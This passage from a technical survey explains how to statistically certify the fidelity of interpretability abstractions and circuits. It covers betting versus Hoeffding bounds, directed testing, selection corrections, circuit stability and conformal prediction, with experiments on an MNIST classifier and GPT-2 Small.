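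The layer was compressed in four ways. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least across the training images, and random pruning removes units at random. What Asiaee calls soft intervention merges units using learned linear maps, and hard pruning sets units to zero and deletes their connections to the next layer. Each test draws two images, swaps each coordinate with probability p in both networks, and compares the digits that the two networks predict. The table gives the results for p = 0.1 at 95% confidence, where F = 1 − R is the fidelity.

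| Abstraction | Units kept | Estimated F | Tests to certify F ≥ 0.90, Hoeffding | Tests to certify F ≥ 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned copy | 512 | 1.000 | 889 | 64 |
| Variance-based | 256 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Variance-based | 128 | 0.917 | not within 10,000 | 4,725 |
| Variance-based | 64 | 0.633 | not within 10,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Soft intervention | 256 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
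| Soft intervention | 128 | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
| Soft intervention | 64 | 0.929 | not within 10,000 | 1,813 |
| Random | 256 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

Betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 13 to 26 for the pruned networks that both methods certified. The comparison favors betting because the Hoeffding sequence is the loosest method available for scores of 0 and 1. For the network pruned to 256 units by variance, certifying the stricter claim F ≥ 0.95 took 252 tests with betting and 6,888 with Hoeffding.

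Variance-based pruning to 256 units needed the same number of tests as the perfect map, so its run contained no failures. A map with R = 1% has no failures in 64 tests about half the time, so another run could easily have taken 90 or more. Stopping times vary even more when the true fidelity is close to the target. The table lists 4,725 tests for variance-based pruning to 128 units, but in a separate comparison Asiaee repeated the procedure with five random seeds and found a median of 1,217.

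At p = 0.5, no compressed network reached F ≥ 0.90. The best, again variance-based pruning to 256 units, had an estimated fidelity of 0.689 after 5,000 tests. Hard pruning stayed near 0.10 at both swap probabilities, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. (Asiaee also varied the swap probability and the score more systematically, which matters for the choice of intervention distribution.)

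The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". Earlier research had identified a circuit, a set of attention heads that seemed to produce the right name. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced the circuit's activations with those from the original prompt, and measured what fraction of the model's preference for the right name returned.

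For the full circuit of 13 heads, the average recovery was 0.972. Betting certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for Hoeffding. Betting certified at least 0.95 after 357 tests, while Hoeffding did not certify it within the budget of 2,000. For a circuit of three heads, betting certified at least 0.90 after 110 tests. Betting needed more than 64 tests partly because the scores average about 0.97 instead of 1, so a typical test adds 3.6% to the capital instead of 5%.

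This experiment has no high-level model, so it certifies the effect of some components, not the fidelity of an abstraction map. The raw recovery ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, but the bounds require a score with a known range, so Asiaee clips it to between 0 and 1. If restoring a circuit overshoots the original behavior, that counts as a full recovery. The certificate applies to the average clipped score, which can differ from the average raw score.

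Both experiments use small models and score only their outputs, not the intermediate variables. A larger model would need no more tests, but each test would take more computing time.

To check the coverage of the intervals, Asiaee estimated R for one of the MNIST abstractions from 100,000 random tests and then ran each procedure 500 times, with up to 2,000 tests per run. In the harshest version, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped the run as soon as the interval excluded a preset value. The betting intervals contained R in 96.6% of these runs at a nominal 95%, and in 93.0% at a nominal 90%. The Hoeffding intervals always contained R, which confirms that much of their error budget goes unused.

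### Steering the tests toward failures

A directed search changes which tests the tester runs, so a plain average of the results no longer estimates R, the failure rate under Π. Suppose that 90% of the interventions under Π are ordinary and fail 1% of the time, and the other 10% are suspicious and fail 20% of the time. R is then 2.9%, but a tester who concentrates on the suspicious interventions will see a much higher failure rate.

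Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights. Before each test, the tester uses the results so far to build a proposal q, which favors interventions that seem likely to fail. The tester then draws an intervention I from the mixture (1−α)Π + αq and multiplies the resulting score by

w = Π(I) / ((1−α)Π(I) + αq(I)).

The denominator is the probability of drawing I, so multiplying it by the weight gives back Π(I). Every intervention therefore contributes to the expected score in its original proportion, and the weighted average still estimates R. In the example, let α be 0.3 and let q contain only suspicious interventions. The tester then draws suspicious interventions 37% of the time, and 8.0% of tests fail. Ordinary interventions get a weight of 1.43 and suspicious ones get 0.27. The weighted failure rate is 0.63 × 0.01 × 1.43 + 0.37 × 0.20 × 0.27, which is again 2.9%.

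Because the tester draws from Π with probability 1−α, the mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1−α). Without that minimum probability, an intervention that was almost never sampled would need an enormous weight when it was. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial in which most weights are 5 but a small subgroup of patients has a weight of 1,000, and a bound based on the worst case would be far too wide for everyone else.

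The guarantee requires the tester to choose q before seeing the test result and to keep drawing the inputs at random from D. Under Asiaee's theorem, the tester can steer the interventions but not the base inputs. q can otherwise be anything, even a single hand-picked swap. But if that swap is one of 10⁷⁷ equally likely ones, its weight is practically zero, so a failure there barely changes the estimate of R.

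The weights make certification slower. The betting method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it divides the weighted scores by their largest possible value, 1/(1−α). With α = 0.3, proving R ≤ 0.10 requires proving that the rescaled score averages at most 0.07. A clean test scores zero whatever its weight, but now adds at most 3.5% to the capital instead of 5%. The table shows the effect for variance-based pruning to 256 units at p = 0.1. The middle column follows from Asiaee's betting rule, and the last column is the median number of tests over three runs.

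| α | Tests to certify F ≥ 0.90 if none fails | Median in Asiaee's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 79 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 206 | 255 |

The rescaling explains less than half of the extra tests up to α = 0.3, about two-thirds at α = 0.5, and three-quarters at α = 0.7. The remainder, between 22 and 49 tests, is roughly the delay that one failure per run could cause. With the Hoeffding method, the increase at α = 0.3 is even larger. The interval becomes 1.43 times as wide, so the tester needs about twice as many tests.

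*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), the closest predecessor of this method, also uses the fact that the weights must average 1, so clean tests contribute information through their weights. Asiaee's version doesn't use this fact.

Directed sampling should do better when the tester wants to show that a map is bad, because failures then increase the capital and a directed sampler produces more of them, although each has a lower weight. To test this, Asiaee compared three samplers on two tasks, with α = 0.3 and five random seeds. The first task was to show that F is below 0.70 for a map with fidelity of about 0.55. The second was to certify F ≥ 0.90 for a map with fidelity of about 0.92. One directed sampler favored units with large weights to the next layer. The other updated its proposal after every 100 tests, based on how often swapping each unit had led to a failure.

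| Sampler | Median tests to show F < 0.70 | Median tests to certify F ≥ 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from Π | 88 | 1,217 |
| Directed by connection weights | 201 | 1,708 |
| Directed by past failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that using past failures to direct the tests helps to find failures but hurts certification. The claim about certification fits the data, but the evidence that it helps to find failures is weak. Sampling by past failures beat the other directed sampler on all five seeds and plain sampling on three of them, but plain sampling had the lowest median in both tasks.

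The first task was also a poor test of directed search, because the map failed on almost half of all interventions and plain sampling could find failures easily. The sampler that learns from failures made its first update only after 100 tests, and by then plain sampling had usually finished. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of a related problem that also found that plain uniform sampling may be competitive.

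A directed search helps more when failures are rare and clustered. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found such clusters in the errors of language models and trained a sampler to concentrate on them. A directed search can also provide evidence that a system fails somewhere, whatever its average failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor bet against any sequence of subgroups that look like failure modes. No betting strategy can be expected to win if the null hypothesis is true, so winning is evidence of such a failure.

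## What changes when the map was fitted to data or picked from many?

The 299-test plan for certifying R ≤ 0.01 works when the researcher fixes the map before drawing the tests. But researchers get most maps by training them with gradient descent, or by trying many layers and directions and keeping the best one. The map's score on the data used to fit or select it is then too high on average.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate maps, each with a disagreement rate R of 2%. Each map has a 0.98²⁹⁹, or 0.24%, chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. If the candidates fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 91%. The researcher will therefore probably find a map with a perfect score, even though it is no better than the others.

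The bias is general. Let R̂ⱼ be the observed failure rate of candidate j and Rⱼ its true rate. The average of a minimum can't exceed the minimum of the averages, so

E[minⱼ R̂ⱼ] ≤ minⱼ E[R̂ⱼ] = minⱼ Rⱼ.

Suppose we select the map with the lowest observed failure rate from several candidates, where map j has true failure rate Rⱼ. That lowest observed rate is on average at most minⱼ Rⱼ, while the selected map's true rate is at least minⱼ Rⱼ, so its observed rate is on average too low. The same inequality applies when we use gradient descent to choose a map from infinitely many by minimizing failures on the training data.

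### Fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to split the data, fit and select the map on one part, and test it on the other. The selected map then counts as fixed, so 299 tests without a failure are enough, however long the search took.

The new tests need inputs that weren't used to fit the map. A new pairing of two training inputs doesn't count, because the fitting procedure has already adapted the map to both. If a researcher adjusts the map after seeing the test results, the test data also become training data.

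Even if a researcher draws fresh tests for every attempt, the risk of a false certificate accumulates. If they test 20 bad maps with a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 64%. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, the researcher can halve the allowed risk at each attempt, starting at 2.5%. The first attempt then needs 368 clean tests, the second 437 and the third 505.

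### A union bound over the candidates

A researcher with few inputs may want to select and certify a map on the same tests. For a finite set of K candidates, a union bound corrects for this by allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/K. The bound holds whether or not the candidates tend to fail on the same tests. With 1,000 candidates, the number of clean tests required rises from 299 to 986. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 tests, because the number required grows with the logarithm of K.

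Computing time is a bigger problem. All 1,000 candidates can share the same 986 tests, but running every candidate on every test takes 986,000 swaps. Screening each candidate on 100 tests and then running the best one on 299 new tests takes about 100,000 swaps.

K has to count every candidate the researcher might have reported. Training a map for each combination of 12 layers, five token positions, eight subspace sizes and three random seeds produces 1,440 candidates and requires 1,022 clean tests, even if the paper describes only one map. The maps must also be trained on data separate from the test data, because if gradient descent used the test data, the real number of candidates is infinite.

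The shares of δ needn't be equal, but the researcher must assign them before seeing any results. A researcher who strongly expects a particular one of the 1,000 candidates to win can reserve half of δ for it. That candidate then needs 368 clean tests, and each of the others needs 1,055.

### Bounds for a whole class of maps

Distributed alignment search chooses among all k-dimensional subspaces of a layer with d activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn k during training, which enlarges the class of candidate subspaces.

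A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d−k) free parameters. Any k vectors that span it form the rows of a k × d matrix. Row operations leave the subspace unchanged and can usually turn the first k columns into the identity matrix, so only the other k(d−k) entries describe the subspace. GPT-2 small has 768 activations per layer at each token position, so a single direction has 767 parameters and a 64-dimensional subspace has 45,056.

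Storing each parameter in 16 bits gives a crude bound for the whole class, because the class then has 2^(16k(d−k)) members and the union bound applies. The table shows how many clean tests each approach needs to certify R ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence.

| Approach | Clean tests |
|---|---|
| Fresh test of one map | 299 |
| Union bound, 10 candidates | 528 |
| Union bound, 1,000 candidates | 986 |
| Union bound, 1 million candidates | 1,673 |
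| PAC-Bayes bound with a divergence of 50 (explained below) | about 5,800 |
| All single directions among 768 activations | about 847,000 |
| All 64-dimensional subspaces of 768 activations | about 50 million |

Counting parameters ignores the fact that many subspaces give nearly the same results. Rademacher complexity takes this into account by measuring how well a class can fit random noise, as *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) explains. Give each test a random sign ξᵢ, +1 or −1, and look for the map whose failures best match the positive signs:

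𝓡ₙ = E[max over maps of (1/n)·Σ ξᵢZᵢ].

With probability at least 1−δ, every map in the class then satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + 2𝓡ₙ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For one fixed map, 𝓡ₙ is zero and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound. If the class can produce every pattern of failures, 𝓡ₙ is 1/2 and the upper bound on R is at least 1, which makes it useless. Very flexible maps can approach this extreme. They can also fit almost any high-level model, which is a separate problem.

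PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea of unequal shares to infinite classes. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a probability distribution P over maps. After fitting, the researcher chooses a second distribution Q, usually concentrated around the fitted map. If the maps drawn from Q pass all n tests, their average disagreement rate R_Q satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

−ln(1−R_Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

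The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far fitting has moved Q away from P. It is small if the fitted map is close to what the researcher expected, or if many nearby maps work equally well. Even a divergence of 50 requires about 19 times as many tests as a fresh sample would. The result also applies to an average over Q, not to the one map the researcher wants to use.

Uniform and PAC-Bayes bounds are mainly useful when fresh inputs are unavailable or when the aim is to explain why a fitting method generalizes. Certifying a particular map almost always takes less work with a test on fresh inputs.

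There seems to be no published generalization bound for abstraction maps learned from a network's activations. The nearest result is by Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*. They learn a linear map between two causal models with known graphs by minimizing the worst error over all noise distributions within some distance of the observed one. They prove that if this distance is large enough, the true distribution falls within it with high probability, which bounds the map's true error.

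The required distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model. Halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, which is 64 times as many for a six-variable example in the paper and about 10²³¹ times as many for a layer of 768 activations. In the paper's experiment with images of colored digits, the theorem's distance of 61.7 gave an error of 215, while a distance of 20 gave an error of 48.

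### Comparing two maps

A researcher who only wants to know which of two maps is better can test both on the same inputs and interventions. Some tests are hard for any map, and failures that both maps share cancel out of the difference between their failure rates.

Suppose map A fails 50 of 1,000 independent tests and map B fails 40. If the maps were equally good and tested on separate samples, a gap at least this large would occur about 28% of the time. Now suppose both maps ran on the same 1,000 tests and failed the same 35, so that A alone failed 15 and B alone failed five. If the maps were equally good, each of those 20 failures would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

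Asiaee used a paired comparison for two compressed versions of the digit classifier, one with merged units and one with randomly pruned units. Both had 256 units, and each test swapped half of the units on average. The merged network's disagreement rate was lower by an estimated 3.3 percentage points. The Hoeffding interval was ±6.7 points around that estimate, too wide to show which network disagreed less with the original. The betting interval was ±1.6 points, which puts the merged network's advantage between 1.7 and 4.9 points. Both networks disagreed with the original on more than 40% of the tests, so neither was a good abstraction.

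### Certifying a list of candidates

Sometimes the goal is a list of good candidates, such as all the attention heads that carry some variable. The union bound limits the chance that the list contains any false entries. A weaker requirement is to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries, below some level α. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, show how to guarantee this even when the candidates' scores depend on one another, as they do when all candidates are tested on the same interventions.

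An e-value is a nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is bad. By Markov's inequality, a bad candidate's e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α, as *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) also explains. The capital from a betting test against a rate of 0.01 is an e-value if the tester always bets on clean results.

The rule is to sort the K e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα), and certify the first k candidates. If a bad candidate with e-value E is certified, then E ≥ K/(kα), so its share of the list, 1/k, is at most αE/K. E has mean at most 1, so each bad candidate adds at most α/K to the expected false share. There are at most K bad candidates, so the expected false share is at most α, whether or not the e-values are independent.

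With 1,000 candidates and α = 0.05, the union bound requires an e-value of 20,000 from each candidate. If 100 candidates reach an e-value of 200, the new rule certifies all 100. At the maximum stake, a candidate needs 528 clean tests to reach 200, compared with 986 to reach 20,000.

The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so a researcher who picks one map from the list for a safety argument can't claim 95% confidence in that map. Asiaee names e-values as the next step for scanning many components. Until then, Asiaee recommends either using the union bound or stating plainly that the intervals are "post-selection" and optimistic.

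### How much circuits vary with the data

The search might also have returned a different map on slightly different data, and testing the selected map can't reveal this. Most of the evidence on this sensitivity concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's components or of the connections (edges) between them.

Early statistical work took the circuit as given. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested whether each of six published circuits performs as well as the full model, whether removing it destroys all information about the task, and whether all its edges are necessary. The last test used a union bound over the edges. The two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. In one of those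 two, removing about half of the edges would not make the circuit less faithful.

The first two tests assume that the circuit has the property and look for evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because the sample is small. A certificate requires evidence that the property holds, so a small sample leads to no certificate. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real defect.

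Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much the discovered circuit varies. They studied EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to a behavior, averages the estimates over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement, reran the discovery, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two.

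Under resampling, the average overlap across three language models and three tasks was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original examples, which may partly explain its lower overlap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

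Part of the variation comes from the network. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Choosing the top edges then amplifies the noise, because a small change in an edge's average effect can move it across the cutoff.

A better estimator can make circuits vary less when the data changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients and found circuits that overlapped as much as before or more. But they also found that GPT-2 small uses different edges for different sentence templates. On a subject-verb agreement task, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. More data can't remove this difference,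 and a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the network does on any one of them.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee of stability. Its procedure works with any circuit discovery algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the component appears with probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and as out if it is absent with probability above τ. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. Because these probabilities are estimates, the procedure uses binomial tests with a union bound over all components.

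The guarantee covers any r additions, removals or replacements of examples. A random deletion removes all the edited examples with probability at least pʳ, and the remaining data are then the same as without the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ, which gives

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p⌋.

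The image experiments used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images in each dataset. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59 but leaves the discovery algorithm very little data. With the 100 prompts in each language dataset, a run would use one prompt on average, and 37% of the random deletions would leave no prompts at all.

The proof also falls slightly short of the theorem. It shows only that the inclusion probability stays above one half, so a majority vote on the edited dataset would give the same answer. The full procedure could still abstain if rerun on that dataset, for example if the probability dropped from 0.96 to 0.6.

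On ImageNet photographs, one network's certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. Anani and colleagues used the same images to find and test the circuits and reported the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, so both figures are probably too high. The gains on other image collections are better evidence, because those images were not used to find the circuits.

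But high accuracy is different from fidelity. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that mislead image classifiers, the full network classified 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so their answers must have differed on at least 87% of the images. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit biased toward the answer "crocodile" would score well.

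The stability of a search doesn't determine the fidelity of the circuit it finds. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable, however badly that circuit matched the network. Conversely, a search can return very different circuits that are about equally faithful. In one of Méloux and colleagues' comparisons, two settings of the discovery method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the same task. The circuits shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs.

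Learning theory connects stability to accuracy on new data. If replacing one training example never changes the results much, the training error must be close to the true error. That argument requires stability on every dataset the researcher might have drawn, but Certified Circuits guarantees stability only near the dataset actually drawn.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies fidelity directly by using a verifier to prove that a fixed circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input in a small region around chosen examples. According to Anani and colleagues, exact verifiers restrict this method to small networks. For a larger network, a researcher can use Certified Circuits to find a stable circuit and then measure how often it disagrees with the network on fresh inputs.

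## What can conformal prediction guarantee about a high-level variable?

A certificate such as R ≤ 0.01 describes a map's average performance, so it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to trust the map on a particular input. Conformal prediction gives each new input a set of possible values that contains the correct one with a probability the engineer chooses in advance, such as 90%. A larger set indicates a less certain reading. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s for predictions of any kind, and it needs little change for high-level variables.

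### From a decoder to a set of values

The engineer needs a decoder, which takes activations and assigns a probability to each possible value of the variable. The correct value is the one that the high-level model gives under the matching intervention. In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, one part of the data trains the decoder and another part calibrates it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe, which takes this form for an abstraction map:

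1. Train the decoder, and don't change it afterward.
2. Draw n fresh calibration tests, each consisting of an input from D and an intervention from Π. Run the network and the high-level model on each, and record the activations A and the correct value V.
3. Give each test the score S = 1 − p(V | A), where p is the decoder's probability. The score is high when the decoder gives the correct value a low probability.
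4. Sort the scores and let q be the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. For a new test, output the set of all values v with 1 − p(v | A) ≤ q.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, q is the 901st smallest score. Suppose the variable is "the first two objects are equal" and q is 0.7. The set then includes every value with a probability of at least 0.3. If the decoder gives True a probability of 0.9, the set is {True}. If it gives True 0.6 and False 0.4, the set contains both. With a better decoder, q might be 0.3, which raises the minimum probability to 0.7. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then produce an empty set, which counts as a miss.

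The decoder should read a variable that the network computes after the swap. If it reads only the swapped-in activations, it gets the same numbers as on an ordinary run of the source, so the intervention tests nothing new.

The coverage guarantee holds for any decoder, but a bad decoder produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are random noise. For a variable with ten possible values and α = 0.1, such scores would produce sets of about nine values.

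### Why the sets contain the correct value

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the tests doesn't depend on their order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the result in several ways, and the shortest argument uses ranks. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the correct value on the new test. The set contains that value exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, which happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are smaller than Sₙ₊₁. If there are no ties, this means that Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. The decoder was already fixed, so the scores are exchangeable too, and Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. Therefore

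P(the set contains the correct value) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

Ties can only raise this probability. Without them, it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

Independent draws from D × Π are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed list. A researcher with a pool of 1,000 inputs can therefore calibrate on a random selection of the pool's 999,000 ordered pairs, and the guarantee will hold for another random pair from the same pool. It won't hold for new inputs, because calibration tests that share inputs with each other are not exchangeable with a test that shares none of their inputs. A guarantee for new inputs again requires disjoint pairs. A directed search for failures also breaks exchangeability, because earlier results determine which tests are run later.

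The procedure needs k ≤ n, which requires at least (1−α)/α calibration tests, or nine for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer, the set has to include every value.

### One calibration set may be unlucky

Ninety-nine tests support a weaker claim than the 299 clean tests that certify R ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence. The conformal probability is an average over the new test and all the calibration sets that the researcher might have drawn.

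The conformal guarantee is an average over calibrations, so the error rate after a particular calibration can exceed α. Suppose the score is 0 when the decoder's most probable value is correct and 1 when it is wrong, with n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.01. The conformal set contains only the decoder's top value if the decoder is right on all 99 examples, and every value otherwise. A miss therefore requires 99 correct predictions followed by an error on the new example. By exchangeability, a single error among 100 examples is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability of a miss is at most 1%. But a decoder that is wrong 3% of the time is right on all 99 examples in about 5% of calibrations, and its sets then miss the correct value 3% of the time. The average stays below 1% because the sets from the other 95% of calibrations contain every value and never miss.

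Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe how much coverage varies between calibration sets. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution across calibration sets. For n = 1,000 calibration tests and α = 0.1, this is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 88.4%. The standard deviation is 3.0 points for 100 tests and 0.3 points for 10,000.

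An engineer with a single calibration set can ask for a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration draw, the sets miss the correct value at most a fraction α of the time. This is a certificate in the earlier sense, with the miss rate in place of R and α as the tolerance. It requires a higher threshold q. Lindemann and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to add √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the quantile level. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this moves q from the 901st score to the 940th. An exact binomial calculation needs only the 916th, which leaves 84 calibration scores above the threshold, the same number of failures that an exact test of a fixed decoder would allow. Choosing the threshold on the same data requires no further correction because the miss rate can only fall as the threshold rises.

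### From sets to a bound on disagreement

A set that consists of one wrong value is a miss, so

P(the set is a single wrong value) ≤ α.

Dividing by the share of sets that have one value gives a bound on how often those sets are wrong:

P(wrong | single value) ≤ α / P(single value).

At α = 0.1, the bound is 12.5% if 80% of the sets have a single value and 50% if only 20% do. If 10% or fewer do, the bound is at least 100%, so it is uninformative. The engineer can estimate P(single value) without the high-level model, because this only requires running the network and the decoder.

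A similar argument covers a decoder that always reports its most probable value. If that value is wrong, the set is empty, consists of that wrong value, or contains several values. The first two cases are misses, so

P(most probable value is wrong) ≤ α + P(the set has several values).

If α = 0.05 and 3% of the prediction sets contain several values, the decoder is wrong at most 8% of the time. If the variable is the network's output and the decoder is the network's output probabilities, this bounds the disagreement rate R.

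These bounds are loose because they assume the worst about where the misses fall. Suppose the engineer keeps the threshold fixed and runs 1,000 fresh tests, and 800 of them give a single value, which is wrong in 16 cases. The exact binomial bound is then about 3%, meaning that at most that share of single-value sets is wrong, with 95% confidence. The ratio at α = 0.1 gives a bound of 12.5%. Conformal prediction is useful for producing the sets, but a binomial test on fresh data is better for certifying an error rate.

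### Coverage for every input is impossible

Coverage can be 90% overall and still vary widely between inputs. The sets might always be right on three-quarters of the tests and right only 60% of the time on the rest. In Li and colleagues' network, for example, swaps between groups of inputs failed much more often than swaps within a group.

Coverage of 90% for each input separately would be better, but no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) attributes the result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). For numerical variables, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) restates the result for individual inputs that have probability zero.

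The reason is easiest to see for a variable that is either True or False. If an input x is so rare that it almost certainly won't appear in the calibration data, those data would look the same whether the correct value at x was True or False. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at x in either case must therefore include each value in its set for x at least 90% of the time. This means the set contains both values at least 80% of the time, however good the decoder is.

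The result rules out a guarantee for all untested inputs at once, but weaker guarantees are possible. An engineer who cares about one input can calibrate on many interventions drawn for it, which gives coverage over interventions on that input. The engineer can also calibrate separately on each of several groups, as *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes. Swaps within a group and swaps between groups would then have separate thresholds, and each type would reach 90% coverage. The engineer has to define the groups before seeing the calibration results, and each group needs its own tests, so 20 groups with 1,000 tests each require 20,000 tests.

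A different score can also make coverage more even, though this isn't guaranteed. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score 1 − p(V | A) tends to give too little coverage on hard cases and too much on easy ones. Their alternative score adds up the decoder's probabilities from the most probable value down to the correct one.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Counting each set as right or wrong is too crude for some purposes. If a high-level model has ten variables, an engineer might want to limit the average share of variables whose correct value is missing from its set. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to losses of this kind. The loss L(λ) must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never increase as the parameter λ makes the sets larger. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

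(n·L̄(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α,

where L̄(λ) is the average loss on the calibration tests. The expected loss on a new test is then at most α. Adding B treats the new test as if it had the worst possible loss. For ordinary misses with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the rule allows 99 misses, which leads back to the 901st score.

The guarantee can fail badly if the loss sometimes increases with λ. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs such a loss whose expected value can be arbitrarily close to the maximum B. Requiring that the loss never increase with λ also excludes a loss that matters for abstraction maps, which is 1 if the set is a single wrong value and 0 otherwise. This loss can rise from 0 to 1 when an empty set gains a wrong value, then return to 0 when the set gains a second value.

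*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any higher one. The new loss never increases with λ and is never smaller than the original, so the guarantee holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the original proof into two steps, showing first that a monotone loss makes the procedure stable when one data point is removed, and then that this stability is enough to control the risk. Other stable procedures can therefore have a guarantee even if the loss is not monotone.

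### Probes that predict a language model's behavior

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied ideas from conformal prediction to the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to predict its final answer before it wrote out any reasoning. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations at the last input token in the 18th of the model's 32 layers. If the probe's highest probability reached a threshold, the system returned the probe's prediction. Otherwise, the model reasoned and answered as usual.

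On 27 text classification datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They made confident predictions on about 15%, 44% and 83% of cases in three datasets, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. The probes did worse when the model's outputs were long, and they were close to random at predicting whether its answer would be wrong.

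Ashok and May wanted at least 90% of confident predictions to match the model's behavior, so they chose the lowest threshold that met this target on validation data. In one experiment, on whether the model would follow a required output format, only 84% matched. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, but the threshold rule also lacked a conformal guarantee, because it made no correction for sample size and the error rate among confident predictions can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

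Standard conformal sets would not have guaranteed 90% accuracy among the single-valued sets either. At α = 0.1, if only 15% of the sets have a single value, the bound on their error rate is 67%. A binomial test of the chosen threshold on fresh data would have given a valid bound.

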